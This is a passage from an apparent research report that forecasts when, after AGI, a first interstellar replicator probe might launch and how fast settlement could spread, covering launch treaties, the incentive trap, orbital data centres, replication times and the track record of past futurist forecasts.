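Some of the proposed limits would take effect only under certain conditions, such as when an intelligence explosion starts or when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. 80,000 Hours puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion a year and government space budgets at about $70 billion, which together come to roughly a third of 1% of the world economy. Most of that money pays for satellites and services used on Earth, so a rule that counted it could take effect before anyone had mined an asteroid. A rule that counted only materials and energy obtained in space would take effect much later, and might leave little time before the space economy overtook Earth's. If the space economy started at 1% and doubled every year while Earth's did not grow, it would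 overtake Earth's in less than seven years.

Diplomacy is often slow. Forethought's model for temporary agreements is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat started under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the US to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements began five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. Forethought would also like new space laws to expire unless legislators renew them. The laws might expire after 20 years, or after AIs have done a set amount of computing, since AIs could do a great deal of thinking in 20 years.

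In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a longer delay. Once humanity is safe from extinction, he says, it should begin a "long reflection", a period for working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything that can't be undone. Sending out replicators would be very hard to reverse, so it would have to wait. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that only something like a world government could hold everyone back for so long. 80,000 Hours argues that getting all of humanity to agree on a pause would be much harder if separate groups had already rushed to settle other places, which supports Ord's view that reflection should come before expansion.

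Governments in the solar system may also refuse for a more selfish reason, which is that they could not police a settlement several light years away and their descendants might one day have to deal with a rival there. They could send machines that only gather resources and ship them home, but the transport would be extremely expensive, because bringing back one kilogram at a tenth of light speed takes about 125 gigawatt-hours, before any losses. A government that trusted its AI to keep the same goals for centuries would worry less about losing control.

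### Enforcement and rivalry

80,000 Hours doubts that simply trying to delay space expansion will work, because serious delay can require more international agreement than is feasible. Companies want to profit from space, and governments fear that an adversary will come to dominate it. 80,000 Hours is more hopeful about deciding in advance how to allocate property and settle disputes. It also suggests that countries may agree more easily about other stars than about asteroid mining, since no present government expects to gain much from the stars and each can look generous while giving up little.

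Forethought is more optimistic about limiting physical growth than about limiting software progress. Power stations and factories take time to build and rivals can see them, so the US and China could each limit construction for a year, check on the other, and continue if both had complied. Neither country's leaders would want an economy that doubled every six months, because they could easily lose power as a result.

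A ban on launches would be harder to keep than a limit on power stations, because a single violation may be enough to defeat its purpose. But the launcher would be hard to hide, since even Starshot's would be nearly three kilometres wide. If a probe left for Proxima Centauri at a tenth of light speed in violation of the ban, other countries would have 21 years to launch one twice as fast that arrived at the same time. That should make governments less nervous about waiting, although it would not undo the first launch.

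### Whether a launch pays

The first report from a probe that takes 42 years to reach Proxima Centauri would arrive home 46 years after launch. At 5% annual interest, a dollar received then is worth about 11 cents today. If the economy could double every year for that long, a dollar invested at home would grow 70-trillion-fold. While such growth lasts, almost any investment at home looks better than a starship.

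This argument applies far more to expensive missions than to cheap ones. Launching a 30-gram replicator would take 94 gigawatt-hours of energy, which would cost around $10 million at ordinary electricity prices. People spend that much on projects with no prospect of profit, and Milner pledged ten times as much for Starshot. The launcher costs far more, but a sender might be able to borrow one built for another purpose.

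### Leaving later to arrive sooner

A sender who cares about arrival also has a reason to wait for a faster craft. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this the incentive trap: nobody sets out, because everyone expects a later ship to overtake them. He found that the trap has an end. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, gives the formulas. If a craft leaving today would take T years and speeds double every h years, then a craft that leaves after t years arrives after:

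total time = t + T × 2^(−t/h)

The total is smallest when:

t = (h / 0.69) × ln(0.69 × T / h)

If a flight launched today would take 100 years and achievable speeds double every 15 years, waiting 33 years and then flying for 22 gives the earliest arrival, after 55 years instead of 100. Once the flight time has fallen to the doubling time divided by 0.69, about 22 years here, waiting longer delays arrival.

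How long to wait before launching depends heavily on the growth rate. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's result that, with growth of 1.4% a year, travellers to a star six light years away should leave in about 635 years, on a trip that would take 145. Heller uses a speed growth rate of 4.72% a year, based on a line from a steam locomotive of 1804 to Voyager 1 in 2015. On that trend, travellers to Alpha Centauri should stop waiting for faster craft once they can reach about 20% of light speed. The trend is a weak guide, though, because no craft launched in the 49 years since Voyager 1 has left the solar system faster.

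The next table applies the method to a flyby of Proxima Centauri, starting from a craft that could leave today at 1% of light speed. It includes Heller's correction for the light-speed limit.

| Speed doubles every | Best wait | Flight time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 years | None | 420 years | 420 years |
| 100 years | 154 years | 144 years | 298 years |
| 50 years | 127 years | 72 years | 199 years |
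| 15 years | 64 years | 22 years | 86 years |
| 2 years | 13 years | 6 years | 19 years |

If progress is very slow, waiting is pointless. Somewhat faster progress justifies a wait of more than a century, and very fast progress shortens the wait to about a decade. The last row roughly matches an industrial explosion. Speed grows with the square root of energy, so if the energy supply doubles every year, speed doubles every two years. A craft launched after those 13 years travels at about three quarters of light speed. Even a craft flying at almost light speed would shorten the trip by less than a year and a half, so there is no longer a reason to wait.

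A replicator that carries fission fuel for braking gains less from each doubling of energy supply, because the fuel it needs rises steeply with speed. If energy supply doubles every 20 years, about today's pace, a sender who can already launch one at 10% of light speed should do so at once. If it doubles every year, the sender should wait about ten years and launch at 29% of light speed, so that the replicator arrives 25 years from now instead of 42. If it doubles every month, the wait should be about three years. AGI could therefore delay a launch by up to a decade, if the sender is patient and cares only about the arrival date.

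In the closing paragraph that Centauri Dreams quotes, Kennedy argues that it is wrong to delay in the hope that some discovery will beat the known growth rate, because one discovery in one field is unlikely to change the overall trend much. AGI would be an exception if it sped up most fields at once. Anyone who expects AGI within a few years has good reason not to send a slow, expensive craft today.

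The choice between launching now and waiting for faster probes matters less when probes are cheap. Someone who can afford a launch every year can send a slow probe now and faster ones later, and will lose very little if a later one overtakes the first.

### Demand for solar power in space

Companies already want solar power in orbit, although there is little demand for starships. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns American radio frequencies, approved SpaceX's request to launch a million satellites as AI data centres. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the approval requires SpaceX to have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Eight other companies, four of them American, have similar plans.

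Google is further along with hardware, though on a much smaller scale. Beals (2026), in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, announced the launch of the company's first test satellite on 1 October. Ruwitch and Brumfiel (2026), in *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*, describe it as the size of a fridge. It carries four of Google's AI chips. Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, says the company wants to test how launch vibration, radiation and extreme temperatures affect them.

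A solar panel in the right orbit gets nearly constant sunlight and yields three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). Forethought estimates that data centres in orbit would match the cost of those on Earth if launch prices fell to about $100 a kilogram, a fifteenth of the current price. Reaching that price depends almost entirely on SpaceX learning to reuse its Starship rocket many times. Nobody could repair the satellites, and Forethought assumes they would lose about 9% of their computing power a year to failures.

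Sources disagree about how hard it would be to cool data centers in orbit. At an event reported in Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026), Ariel Ekblaw of Rendezvous Robotics compared servers in orbit to little volcanoes. Forethought calculates that lightweight radiators would make up only 2–5% of the total cost, but no one has yet deployed such radiators at the scale needed. Assuming no transformative AI, Forethought forecasts that orbit will hold little of the world's computing before 2030 and perhaps most of the new capacity at some point in the 2030s.

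If each of SpaceX's satellites generated 100 kilowatts, a million would supply 100 gigawatts, about half a percent of present human energy use. Energy production in space would then have to double about 21 more times before a thousandth of its yearly output could launch a 500-tonne replicator. Still, companies with no interest in other stars would have made a start, and demand for computing could pay for most of the industry, so a heavy replicator may not need its own political movement. But all of these satellites would come from factories on Earth, and profit from them doesn't guarantee that anyone will build mines and smelters in space.

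### One willing sender is enough

The reasons to wait have to persuade everyone who could launch. If n actors each have a yearly chance p of launching, independently of each other, then:

chance of no launch after t years = (1 − p)^(n × t)

If one actor has a 2% chance of launching each year, the probability of a launch passes one half after about 34 years. With ten such actors, this takes about three and a half years. A treaty that fully bound five of the ten would extend the time to only about seven years. A treaty that bound nine would extend it to about 34 years, as would one that made all ten a tenth as likely to launch each year.

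Something like this happened with nuclear tests. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, but France and China did not join. France continued atmospheric tests until 1974, and China until 1980.

Real actors are not independent. A rumour that one was about to launch might push the others to hurry. If it raised each one's yearly chance of launching to 20%, a launch by at least one of ten actors would become more likely than not in about four months. All ten might instead look at the costs and risks and decide against launching. If there is a 60% chance that nobody will ever find a launch attractive, the chance of a launch stays below one half however many actors there are. The number of actors will also change, because only a few governments and companies could afford a launcher at first, and more could as industry grew, unless one of them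 used its lead to shut out the rest.

### How many years to allow

Recent approvals for large space projects have been fairly quick. TechSpot's *FCC gives SpaceX the go-ahead to build a million-satellite data center network* (2026) reports that the FCC took a little under ten months to approve the request, which SpaceX filed in January 2026. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision, and the Secure World Foundation, which works on space policy, had asked for a review of collisions, pollution from re-entering satellites and harm to astronomy. The FCC ruled that the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. Smith quotes the astronomers' complaint that no other licensing agency can consider their concerns. Strong opposition can therefore fail to delay a project, because no official is responsible for acting on it.

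Environmental and nuclear reviews take longer. The FAA took about a year and a half to review the effects of Starship launches in Texas, finishing in 2022. In 1997, opponents sued to stop NASA from launching the Cassini probe to Saturn with 33 kilograms of plutonium on board. They lost, and Cassini launched that October.

Projects on the ground can be delayed for much longer. Georgia's two newest nuclear reactors began operating more than 15 years after the owners applied for a licence. Forethought reports that new data centres wait years for a connection to the power grid. In 2026 many American towns also opposed data centres, and towns have powers over land that nobody has over orbits. But builders with enough money find ways around such obstacles. The AI company xAI installed its own gas generators in Memphis, and Tesla finished a car factory in Shanghai in 168 working days, about a third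 of the usual time.

These cases suggest that a private sender would need one to five years for permits, and a government in a hurry less than one. AGI would speed up the paperwork but not necessarily public consultations or court cases. Most of the permitting could happen during the eight to fifteen years of testing that a cautious sender would want anyway, so ordinary licensing might not delay the launch. It would be more likely to delay a sender who planned to skip most of the tests.

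An international limit on launches could add a much longer delay. Negotiators might need five to ten years to agree on one, and a limit like the one Forethought mentions would then delay launch by 20 years even if nobody renewed it. Some limits last longer, such as the ban on mining in Antarctica that countries agreed to in 1991. Nobody has mined there since, partly because it would hardly be profitable. A ban on interstellar launches would also be easier to maintain at first, when a launch would be expensive and bring no return. It would get harder to maintain as launches became cheap enough for a company or a rich individual.

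A limit that binds every capable actor for 20 years or more seems unlikely unless a shock frightens the main powers into cooperating or a single power is strong enough to impose it. A one-in-five chance of such a limit is a reasonable guess, though anyone who expects a few governments to keep tight control of the most capable AI should put the chance higher. Lack of interest could cause an equally long delay without any law. If only one or two actors could launch a probe and neither wanted to, decades might pass between the first workable probe and its launch.

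## From the first launch to settled stars

A replicator bound for Proxima Centauri has to cross 4.2 light years, brake, find material, copy itself, build a power supply and launch its own probes. The crossing time depends on the distance to the star, but the other steps take about as long at any star, so the total time they add depends on how many stops the expansion makes.

### Stopping, building and leaving again

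Near the Sun, each cubic centimetre of space contains about one atom, usually hydrogen, according to *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026). At a tenth of light speed, collisions with this gas deliver about 23 watts of heat to each square metre of a craft's front. This rises to about 4 kilowatts at half light speed, three times as much as sunlight delivers at Earth, and to nearly 2 megawatts at 99% of light speed. *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (2026) concludes that the gas will hardly slow a probe, but that the heating gets much worse above half light speed and can eventually destroy any unprotected material.

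The flyby probes in *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) would pass Proxima's planet at about 60,000 kilometres a second, or 20% of light speed. A replicator has to stop, and Freitas allowed about four years for fusion rockets to brake from 12% of light speed. Braking from half light speed at 1 g would take six months.

Sails can slow a craft without fuel, but most would not suit a first trip to Proxima. The magnetic sail that Sandberg described to MIRI could take a few hundred light years to stop a craft travelling at 99% of light speed. *Propellantless space exploration* (2025) suggests turning a light sail to reflect the target star's light, but Proxima gives off less than a five-hundredth as much light as the Sun. The first craft to arrive will probably need to carry a rocket or a laser to slow itself down. The first replicator could then build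 a laser to slow later arrivals.

Proxima also has no known gas giant. Freitas's probe lands on a gas giant's moon and gets ten million tonnes of fusion fuel from the planet's atmosphere. He also considered capturing a large comet and allowed five years to find one. A lightweight replicator that needs only rock and starlight could start on any asteroid, if Proxima has asteroids.

In Freitas's thousand-year cycle, the seed takes 500 years to grow into a factory of 346,000 tonnes, and the factory takes another 500 years to build one probe. People usually quote 500 years, which covers only one of these stages. Freitas assumed the seed would grow 1.3% a year, doubling every 52 years. If it doubled every year, it would reach the same size in less than ten years.

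A replicator also needs enough power to launch its copies. A launcher that is 50% efficient and accelerates a one-tonne craft to a tenth of light speed over a month draws about 345 gigawatts. A seed that starts with one watt of solar power must double its power 38 times to supply that. If each doubling takes nine days, as in the fastest of Binder's solar designs, this takes 11 months. If each takes seven months, about what he calculates for a fully automated economy using present methods, it takes 22 years. Replication times of one year and 20 years are therefore reasonable fast and middle cases, provided that the replicator can build the launcher in the same time.

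| Step | Fast | Slow | Basis of the slow figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel to Proxima | 8.5 years | 42 years | A tenth of light speed instead of half |
| Braking | 6 months | 4 years | Freitas's fusion rocket |
| Finding material | 1 month | 5 years | Freitas's search for a comet |
| Growing into a factory | 11 months | 500 years | Freitas's seed |
| Building a power supply | The same 11 months | 38 years | One doubling a year |
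| Building and launching the next probe | 1 month | 500 years | Freitas's factory |

The one-month figures are guesses.

### A timeline for Proxima Centauri

In the next table, replication time is the time from a craft's arrival to the departure of its first copy. The table leaves out the delay from braking. A craft covers less distance while it slows down, which adds at most about two years to the trip.

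| Speed | Replication time | Probe arrives | First copy leaves | Earth hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 1 year | Year 42 | Year 43 | Year 48 |
| 10% | 20 years | Year 42 | Year 62 | Year 67 |
| 10% | 500 years | Year 42 | Year 542 | Year 547 |
| 50% | 1 year | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 14 |
| 50% | 20 years | Year 8 | Year 28 | Year 33 |
| 50% | 500 years | Year 8 | Year 508 | Year 513 |

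If replication takes a year, flying five times as fast saves most of the time before the first copy leaves, because nearly all of that time is flight. The same increase in speed saves only 6% if replication takes 500 years. On Freitas's full cycle of a thousand years, the first copy would leave in about year 1,040 with the slower craft or 1,010 with the faster one.

### Sending probes everywhere at once

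Armstrong and Sandberg propose launching a probe at every target from home. Once a craft is coasting, reaching a distant galaxy requires hardly any more energy than reaching a near one, though it takes longer. People usually imagine interstellar expansion as a series of short hops instead, which Armstrong, in *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, compares to the European age of exploration.

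In the fusion-powered version of their plan, two 15-tonne craft leave for each of 762 million galaxies at 80% of light speed. If each craft carries a 30-gram replicator, launching all 1.5 billion takes about six hours of the Sun's output, at the swarm and launcher efficiencies used earlier. Their other three versions need between 24 minutes and 2.3 hours of that output. The six-hour figure covers only the launch energy, not the time to build the swarm, and the longest flights would last billions of years.

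With 500-tonne replicators, the same four versions take between 754 and 11,400 years. The longest time is for fusion, and it is very sensitive to the rocket's exhaust speed. By the rocket equation, lowering that speed by 45% would raise the time to about half a billion years. Sandberg gave MIRI a figure of a billion years.

Settling the Milky Way is much easier, because a tenth of light speed is fast enough. Armstrong and Sandberg put the number of stars at 250 billion. A full swarm could launch a one-tonne craft to each in about half an hour, or a 500-tonne replicator to each in about four months. But braking the heavy replicators with fission rockets would take more than 400 times as much uranium as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate Mercury contains, so the sender would have to use fusion or let the first replicators build the rest of the fleet elsewhere. Armstrong and Sandberg expect two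 or three generations of replicators to reach nearly every star.

Dust is less of an obstacle to long flights at lower speeds. Sandberg's safe range of about 3,300 light years inside the galaxy is for a very fast craft without a shield. A slower craft can survive hitting larger grains, and the grains that could still destroy it are rarer. Under the dust model in his paper with Armstrong, a craft at half the speed of light could travel roughly 70,000 light years, about 20 times as far. That figure assumes a craft with a cross-section of one square centimetre, and Sandberg warned that nobody has measured how common the larger grains are.

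Wear is probably a bigger problem. A direct flight to the edge of the galaxy, about 25,000 light years away, takes 50,000 years at half light speed and 250,000 years at a tenth of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe's contents can stay inert for that long, but nobody has shown that they can. With short hops, no machine has to last as long, because each generation of probes can build new ones.

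Copying errors can build up over a series of short hops. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues that any replicator with imperfect parts eventually fails this way, and that designers would accept some errors in return for faster copying. If each copy has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, a line of 250 copies has an 8% chance of surviving, while a line of two has a 98% chance. Sending several copies to each star would help, unless they shared a flaw.

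In *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, Valdes and Freitas (1980) found that probes sent directly from home explore the nearest thousand or so stars faster than self-replicating probes do, and that self-replicating probes are faster beyond about 100 light years. But they assumed that the home civilization takes ten years to build each non-replicating probe. If it could build millions a year, direct launches would remain faster out to much greater distances.

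### Reaching the edge of the galaxy

Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, gives a formula for how fast an expansion in hops moves outward:

speed of the front = h / (R + h/v)

Here h is the length of a hop in light years, R is the replication time in years, and v is the probes' speed as a fraction of light speed. Barlow uses hops of 100 light years, and about 15,000 stars lie within that distance. If replication takes 1,000 years and the probes travel at 1% of light speed, the front moves at 91% of the probes' speed and crosses the galaxy in about ten million years.

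Hops could be much shorter. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) uses a star density that implies about ten stars within ten light years of a typical star near the Sun. The table compares both hop lengths with a direct flight to the galaxy's edge, assuming the hops follow a straight line.

| Speed | Replication time | Direct flight | 100-light-year hops | 10-light-year hops |
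|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 1 year | 250,000 years | 250,000 years | 253,000 years |
| 10% | 20 years | 250,000 years | 255,000 years | 300,000 years |
| 10% | 500 years | 250,000 years | 375,000 years | 1.5 million years |
| 50% | 1 year | 50,000 years | 50,000 years | 53,000 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 50,000 years | 55,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 50% | 500 years | 50,000 years | 175,000 years | 1.3 million years |

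If probes take 20 years or less to replicate, stopping every 100 light years adds at most a tenth to the journey time. Probes that take 500 years to replicate and make short hops spend most of their time building, so flying faster hardly helps.

*Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (Nicholson and Forgan, 2013) also suggests that flight would take up most of the time needed for expansion. In its simulation, a single probe at roughly Voyager's speed took about ten billion years to visit 200,000 stars, whereas replicating probes took five to ten million years. That is close to the six million years one probe would need just to cross the simulated region. However, the simulation assumed that probes copied themselves in flight without delay and always had the others' destinations. Even with these assumptions, the last few stars took a disproportionate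 share of the time, so a date for settling the galaxy should specify whether it means most stars or all of them.

Older estimates vary more widely. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler argued in 1975 and 1980 that aliens would have reached Earth if they existed. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues report that the two calculated about 650,000 years to cross the galaxy. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* gives Tipler's range for searching the whole galaxy as four million to 300 million years, depending on speed. In Eric Jones's 1978 model, the settlement front moved at only 6% of the ships' speed because settlers left a planet only once its population was large. William Newman and Carl Sagan assumed even slower population growth and so reached the 50 million to a billion years that Armstrong and Sandberg cite.

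Those slow estimates depend on people having children, so they are of little use for predicting how fast self-copying machines would spread. In other models, large parts of the galaxy stay empty because probes have a limited range or because few worlds suit the settlers. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, points out that a shortage of suitable worlds would probably matter less for machines. A replicator needs material and energy, which most stars can probably supply, but not a habitable planet.

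### What a few decades' delay changes

A 30-year delay in the first launch would delay the expansion's arrival at the galaxy's edge by 30 years. That is about 0.01% of the 250,000-year journey at 10% of light speed, or 0.06% of the 50,000-year journey at 50%. The probes' speed matters much more for predicting when the galaxy will be settled, since the difference between those two speeds is 200,000 years of travel.

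The same 30 years could decide who reaches the stars first. A rival that launches identical probes towards the same stars 30 years after the first sender will arrive second at every one. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* describes the first mover's advantage as access without competition, though whether an early arrival could hold a star against a later one is a separate question.

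A faster rival can make up for a late start. The distance at which it catches up is:

distance = head start / (1/v1 − 1/v2)

Here v1 and v2 are the speeds of the first and second craft as fractions of light speed, the head start is in years, and the distance is in light years. If the first craft flies at 10% of light speed and the second leaves 30 years later at 50%, the second overtakes the first after 3.75 light years, just before reaching Proxima. If the first craft instead flies at 45%, it stays ahead for 135 light years.

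Faster replication can also erase a head start. Suppose both senders' probes fly at half light speed in hops of 100 light years, but the first sender's probes take 20 years to replicate and the rival's take one. The rival gains 19 years at each stop, so if it launched 30 years later, it is eight years ahead after two stops.

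## Combining the steps into one forecast

Two chains of work run side by side between AGI and the first interstellar launch. In one, researchers design a probe and engineers test it. In the other, robots multiply, the energy supply grows and builders make a launcher. The launch has to wait for the slower chain, and then for someone who wants to go ahead:

launch = max(research + testing, industry + launcher) + wait

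Here "max" means the larger of the two sums. The chains are also linked at one point, because industry can't multiply in space until researchers have a working replicator. Slow research can therefore delay a Dyson swarm as well as a probe.

The table gives three sets of inputs, chosen from the ranges worked out for each step. They illustrate the method and are not a prediction.

| Step | What it waits for | Fast | Middle | Slow |
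|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AGI | 2.4 years | 11 years | 41 years |
| Testing and permits | Finished design | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| Robots in large numbers | AGI | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
| First two doublings of energy supply | Robots | 4 years | 6.6 years | 11 years |
| Next four doublings, to Earth's 1% heat level | First two doublings | 2 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| Moving industry into space | Those six doublings and a working replicator | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
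| Each later doubling | Industry in space | 2 months | 1 year | 3 years |
| Building the launcher | Enough energy for the probe | 5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Wait for a willing sender | Everything else | None | 5 years | 20 years |
| Mass of the replicator | | 50 kg | 3 tonnes | 500 tonnes |

The research times assume AI that works 100 times as fast as people. The fast case starts from a 40-year human programme, and AI can't speed up 5% of the work. The other two cases start from a century of human work, and AI can't speed up 10% of it in one case and 40% in the other. The replicator's mass determines how much energy the launch needs. The earlier assumption that a society spends at most a thousandth of its yearly energy on one craft still applies.

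### Three worked cases

In the middle case, research and testing take 21 years. The robots, six energy doublings and the launcher take 20.6 years in parallel, so the probe is ready in year 21. It leaves in year 26 because the forecast adds five years for lack of urgency.

A swarm that captures 0.1% of sunlight needs about 32.6 doublings of today's energy supply. The first six happen on Earth and are complete by year 15.6. Moving into space takes three years and the remaining 26.6 doublings take a year each, so the swarm reaches that size in year 45. A full swarm would take ten more years. It would be finished about 40 years after work in space starts, which is within Stone's range of 20 to 60 years.

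The fast case needs no extra energy because its replicator is so light. The design is tested by the middle of year 4, but the launcher isn't finished until year 6. In the slow case, industry reaches Earth's heat limit in year 33 and then has to wait eight years for a working replicator. Moving into space, completing seven more doublings and building the launcher take until year 82, and the wait for a sender lasts until year 102.

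| Case | First interstellar launch | 0.1% Dyson swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Year 6 | Year 12 |
| Middle | Year 26 | Year 45 |
| Slow | Year 102 | Year 130 |

Each case moves nearly all the inputs in the same direction, which is partly realistic. AI that does research quickly would also design better factories and find more faults in simulation, and a society that reinvests little would probably be slow to pay for a starship. But some inputs can move in opposite directions. For example, very fast progress in AI could frighten governments into stopping launches altogether.

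The launch also comes later than an estimate from either chain alone, because both must finish first. Suppose each has an even chance of finishing by year 21. The chance that both have finished by then is 25% if they are independent and 50% if they always run fast or slow together. The true figure is probably somewhere between, so year 26 is a little early for a median.

### Which inputs matter most

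The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time to its fast or slow value.

| Input changed | Launch, fast value | Launch, slow value | Swarm, fast value | Swarm, slow value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research time | Year 26 | Year 56 | Year 45 | Year 70 |
| Wait for a willing sender | 21 | 41 | 45 | 45 |
| Testing and permits | 26 | 36 | 45 | 45 |
| First six energy doublings | 26 | 36 | 40 | 56 |
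| Mass of the replicator | 26 | 36 | 45 | 45 |
| Arrival of robots | 26 | 33 | 43 | 52 |
| Launcher | 26 | 31 | 45 | 45 |
| Moving industry into space | 26 | 26 | 43 | 52 |
| Doubling time in space | 26 | 26 | 23 | 98 |

Research time has the largest effect on the launch date, mostly because of the share of the work that AI can't speed up. The sender's willingness has the second-largest effect. For the swarm, the doubling time in space matters far more than any other factor.

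Almost no single change in the table brings the launch forward by much, because the launch requires both chains to finish and they finish within months of each other. Using the fast values for both research and the first six doublings moves the launch from year 26 to year 19, but either change alone saves less than six months. A delay in either chain, however, is enough to delay the launch.

The ranking depends on the width of each range. Someone who is confident that the share of research AI can't speed up is close to 10% should rank the sender's willingness first.

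### Allowing for a halt, and for never

All three cases end in a launch, so a forecast also needs a probability that no launch ever happens, whether because replicators turn out to be impractical, civilization collapses, or nobody cares enough to send one. It needs a separate probability for a deliberate halt.

To see how these change the median, we treat year 6 and year 102 as roughly the 10th and 90th percentiles for launches that nobody halts. A log-normal curve fits these figures well, and on it a launch is as likely to take more than four times the median as less than a quarter of it. The last column adds a one-in-five chance of a halt that delays every launch by 30 years.

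| Chance that no launch ever happens | Median with no halt | Median with a possible halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Year 26 | Year 35 |
| 10% | Year 30 | Year 40 |
| 25% | Year 42 | Year 51 |
| 40% | Year 75 | Year 84 |
| 50% or more | None | None |

The one-in-four chance that expansion never begins is a defensible guess, and it shifts the median date more than any engineering input except research. If that chance is one half or more, the forecast has no median date. People who disagree about whether anyone will want to expand can give very different dates, even if they agree about every machine involved.

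Allowing for a one-in-four chance that no launch ever happens, and for a possible halt, the chance of a launch within five years of AGI is about 4%. Metaculus forecasters gave only 0.8% to the Voyager question listed beside will_aldred's swarm question, even though overtaking Voyager 1 is much easier. The forecast may well give early launches too much probability.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to add up the best case for each step. The six-year launch needs fast research, quick testing, early robots, a very light replicator and an eager sender. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be one in 100,000. Calling the six-year launch a 10th percentile assumes that when one of these happens, the others nearly always do too.

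Forecasters can also count the same speed-up twice by keeping the full tenfold gain that Forethought expects from AI-directed human labour and then adding robots. Part of that gain comes from advising manual workers and moving office staff into manual jobs, and that part disappears once robots do those jobs.

Assuming a constant doubling time can produce absurd results. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Continuing the trend gives about 75 million a year in 2031, which they consider very speculative because most buyers today want humanoids for research or marketing. Five more years at that rate would give 77 billion a year, about nine per person on Earth. Holding a slow early rate fixed is the opposite mistake. Forethought thinks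 doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, and in the middle case above they fall from more than three years to one.

Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who promoted space colonies, treated what was physically possible as a guide to when it would happen. Dan Luu, a programmer who scored the predictions of well-known futurists, quotes O'Neill's 1981 claim that a fairly small fleet of reusable rockets could carry several hundred million people a year into space and back. The engineering may have been sound, but O'Neill also expected many space colonies by about 2010 and interstellar probes by 2025, and neither happened.

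Switching end points is harder to notice. In the middle case, researchers finish the design in year 11, the probe leaves in year 26, it reaches Proxima Centauri in year 68 at a tenth of light speed, and Earth hears of its arrival in year 72. Someone could call any of these events the start of interstellar expansion. If people switch from the first to the last during a debate, their forecast moves 61 years later even though no one has changed their mind.

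Finally, a scenario describes one path among many, though people quote scenarios as forecasts. *AI 2027*, for example, describes trillions of tons of material in solar orbit by 2035. If a scenario has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of coming true. The same applies to this report's middle case.

### How well such forecasts have done

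Epoch AI defends exploratory engineering with two successes, Tsiolkovsky on rockets and Clarke on satellites. Both were right about what could work, but that is a different skill from predicting when it will happen. Clarke did date some of his other predictions. In 1949 he expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983, which did not happen.

That miss appears in Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, which reports how the group Arb Research scored predictions that Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein made at least 30 years ahead. Excluding ambiguous cases, Clarke was right 47% of the time, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%. Karnofsky chose writers famous for their fiction so that he wouldn't be selecting people for having been right. He considers the results respectable because many of the correct predictions were far from obvious.

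Professional futurists have done about as well but have been overconfident. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that a later panel judged about 45% of these forecasts accurate. He thinks Kahn and Wiener expected 90–95% to come true, although their wording leaves some doubt.

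These scores are unreliable. Luu found the inventor Ray Kurzweil right only 7% of the time, while a project that Karnofsky cites found about as many of his ten-year predictions true as false. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concludes that it is hard to learn much from old forecasts because most are vague, give no probabilities and lack a simple baseline for comparison. The best data, from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, mostly cover political and economic questions a few years ahead. In those data, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed.

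Space forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s are the closest comparison, and they were mostly far too early. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, reviews a 1964 study by the research organization RAND, which questioned 82 experts. They expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. They also underestimated how fast the world's population would grow, expecting 8 billion people in 2100, a number it passed in 2022.

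Money explains more of the failure than engineering does. According to NASA's *50 Years Ago*, a task force told President Nixon in 1969 that, with more than twice the budget, NASA could send people to Mars in the 1980s and build a lunar base and a 50-person space station. Nixon approved only the Space Shuttle, in 1972. NASA expected it to fly in seven years, and it first flew in nine, in 1981. The Mars mission and lunar base weren't funded and didn't happen. A space station wasn't approved until 1984, and its first part didn't reach orbit until 1998.

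The Space Shuttle flew much less often than its planners hoped. The National Space Society's *Visions of the Early Shuttle Program, 1978* describes a published schedule of 487 flights between 1980 and 1992, with two weeks to prepare a Shuttle for its next flight. The Shuttle fleet made 52 flights in that period. A launcher that is ready on time may still fly at a ninth of its planned rate, which matters for a plan to send dozens of probes.

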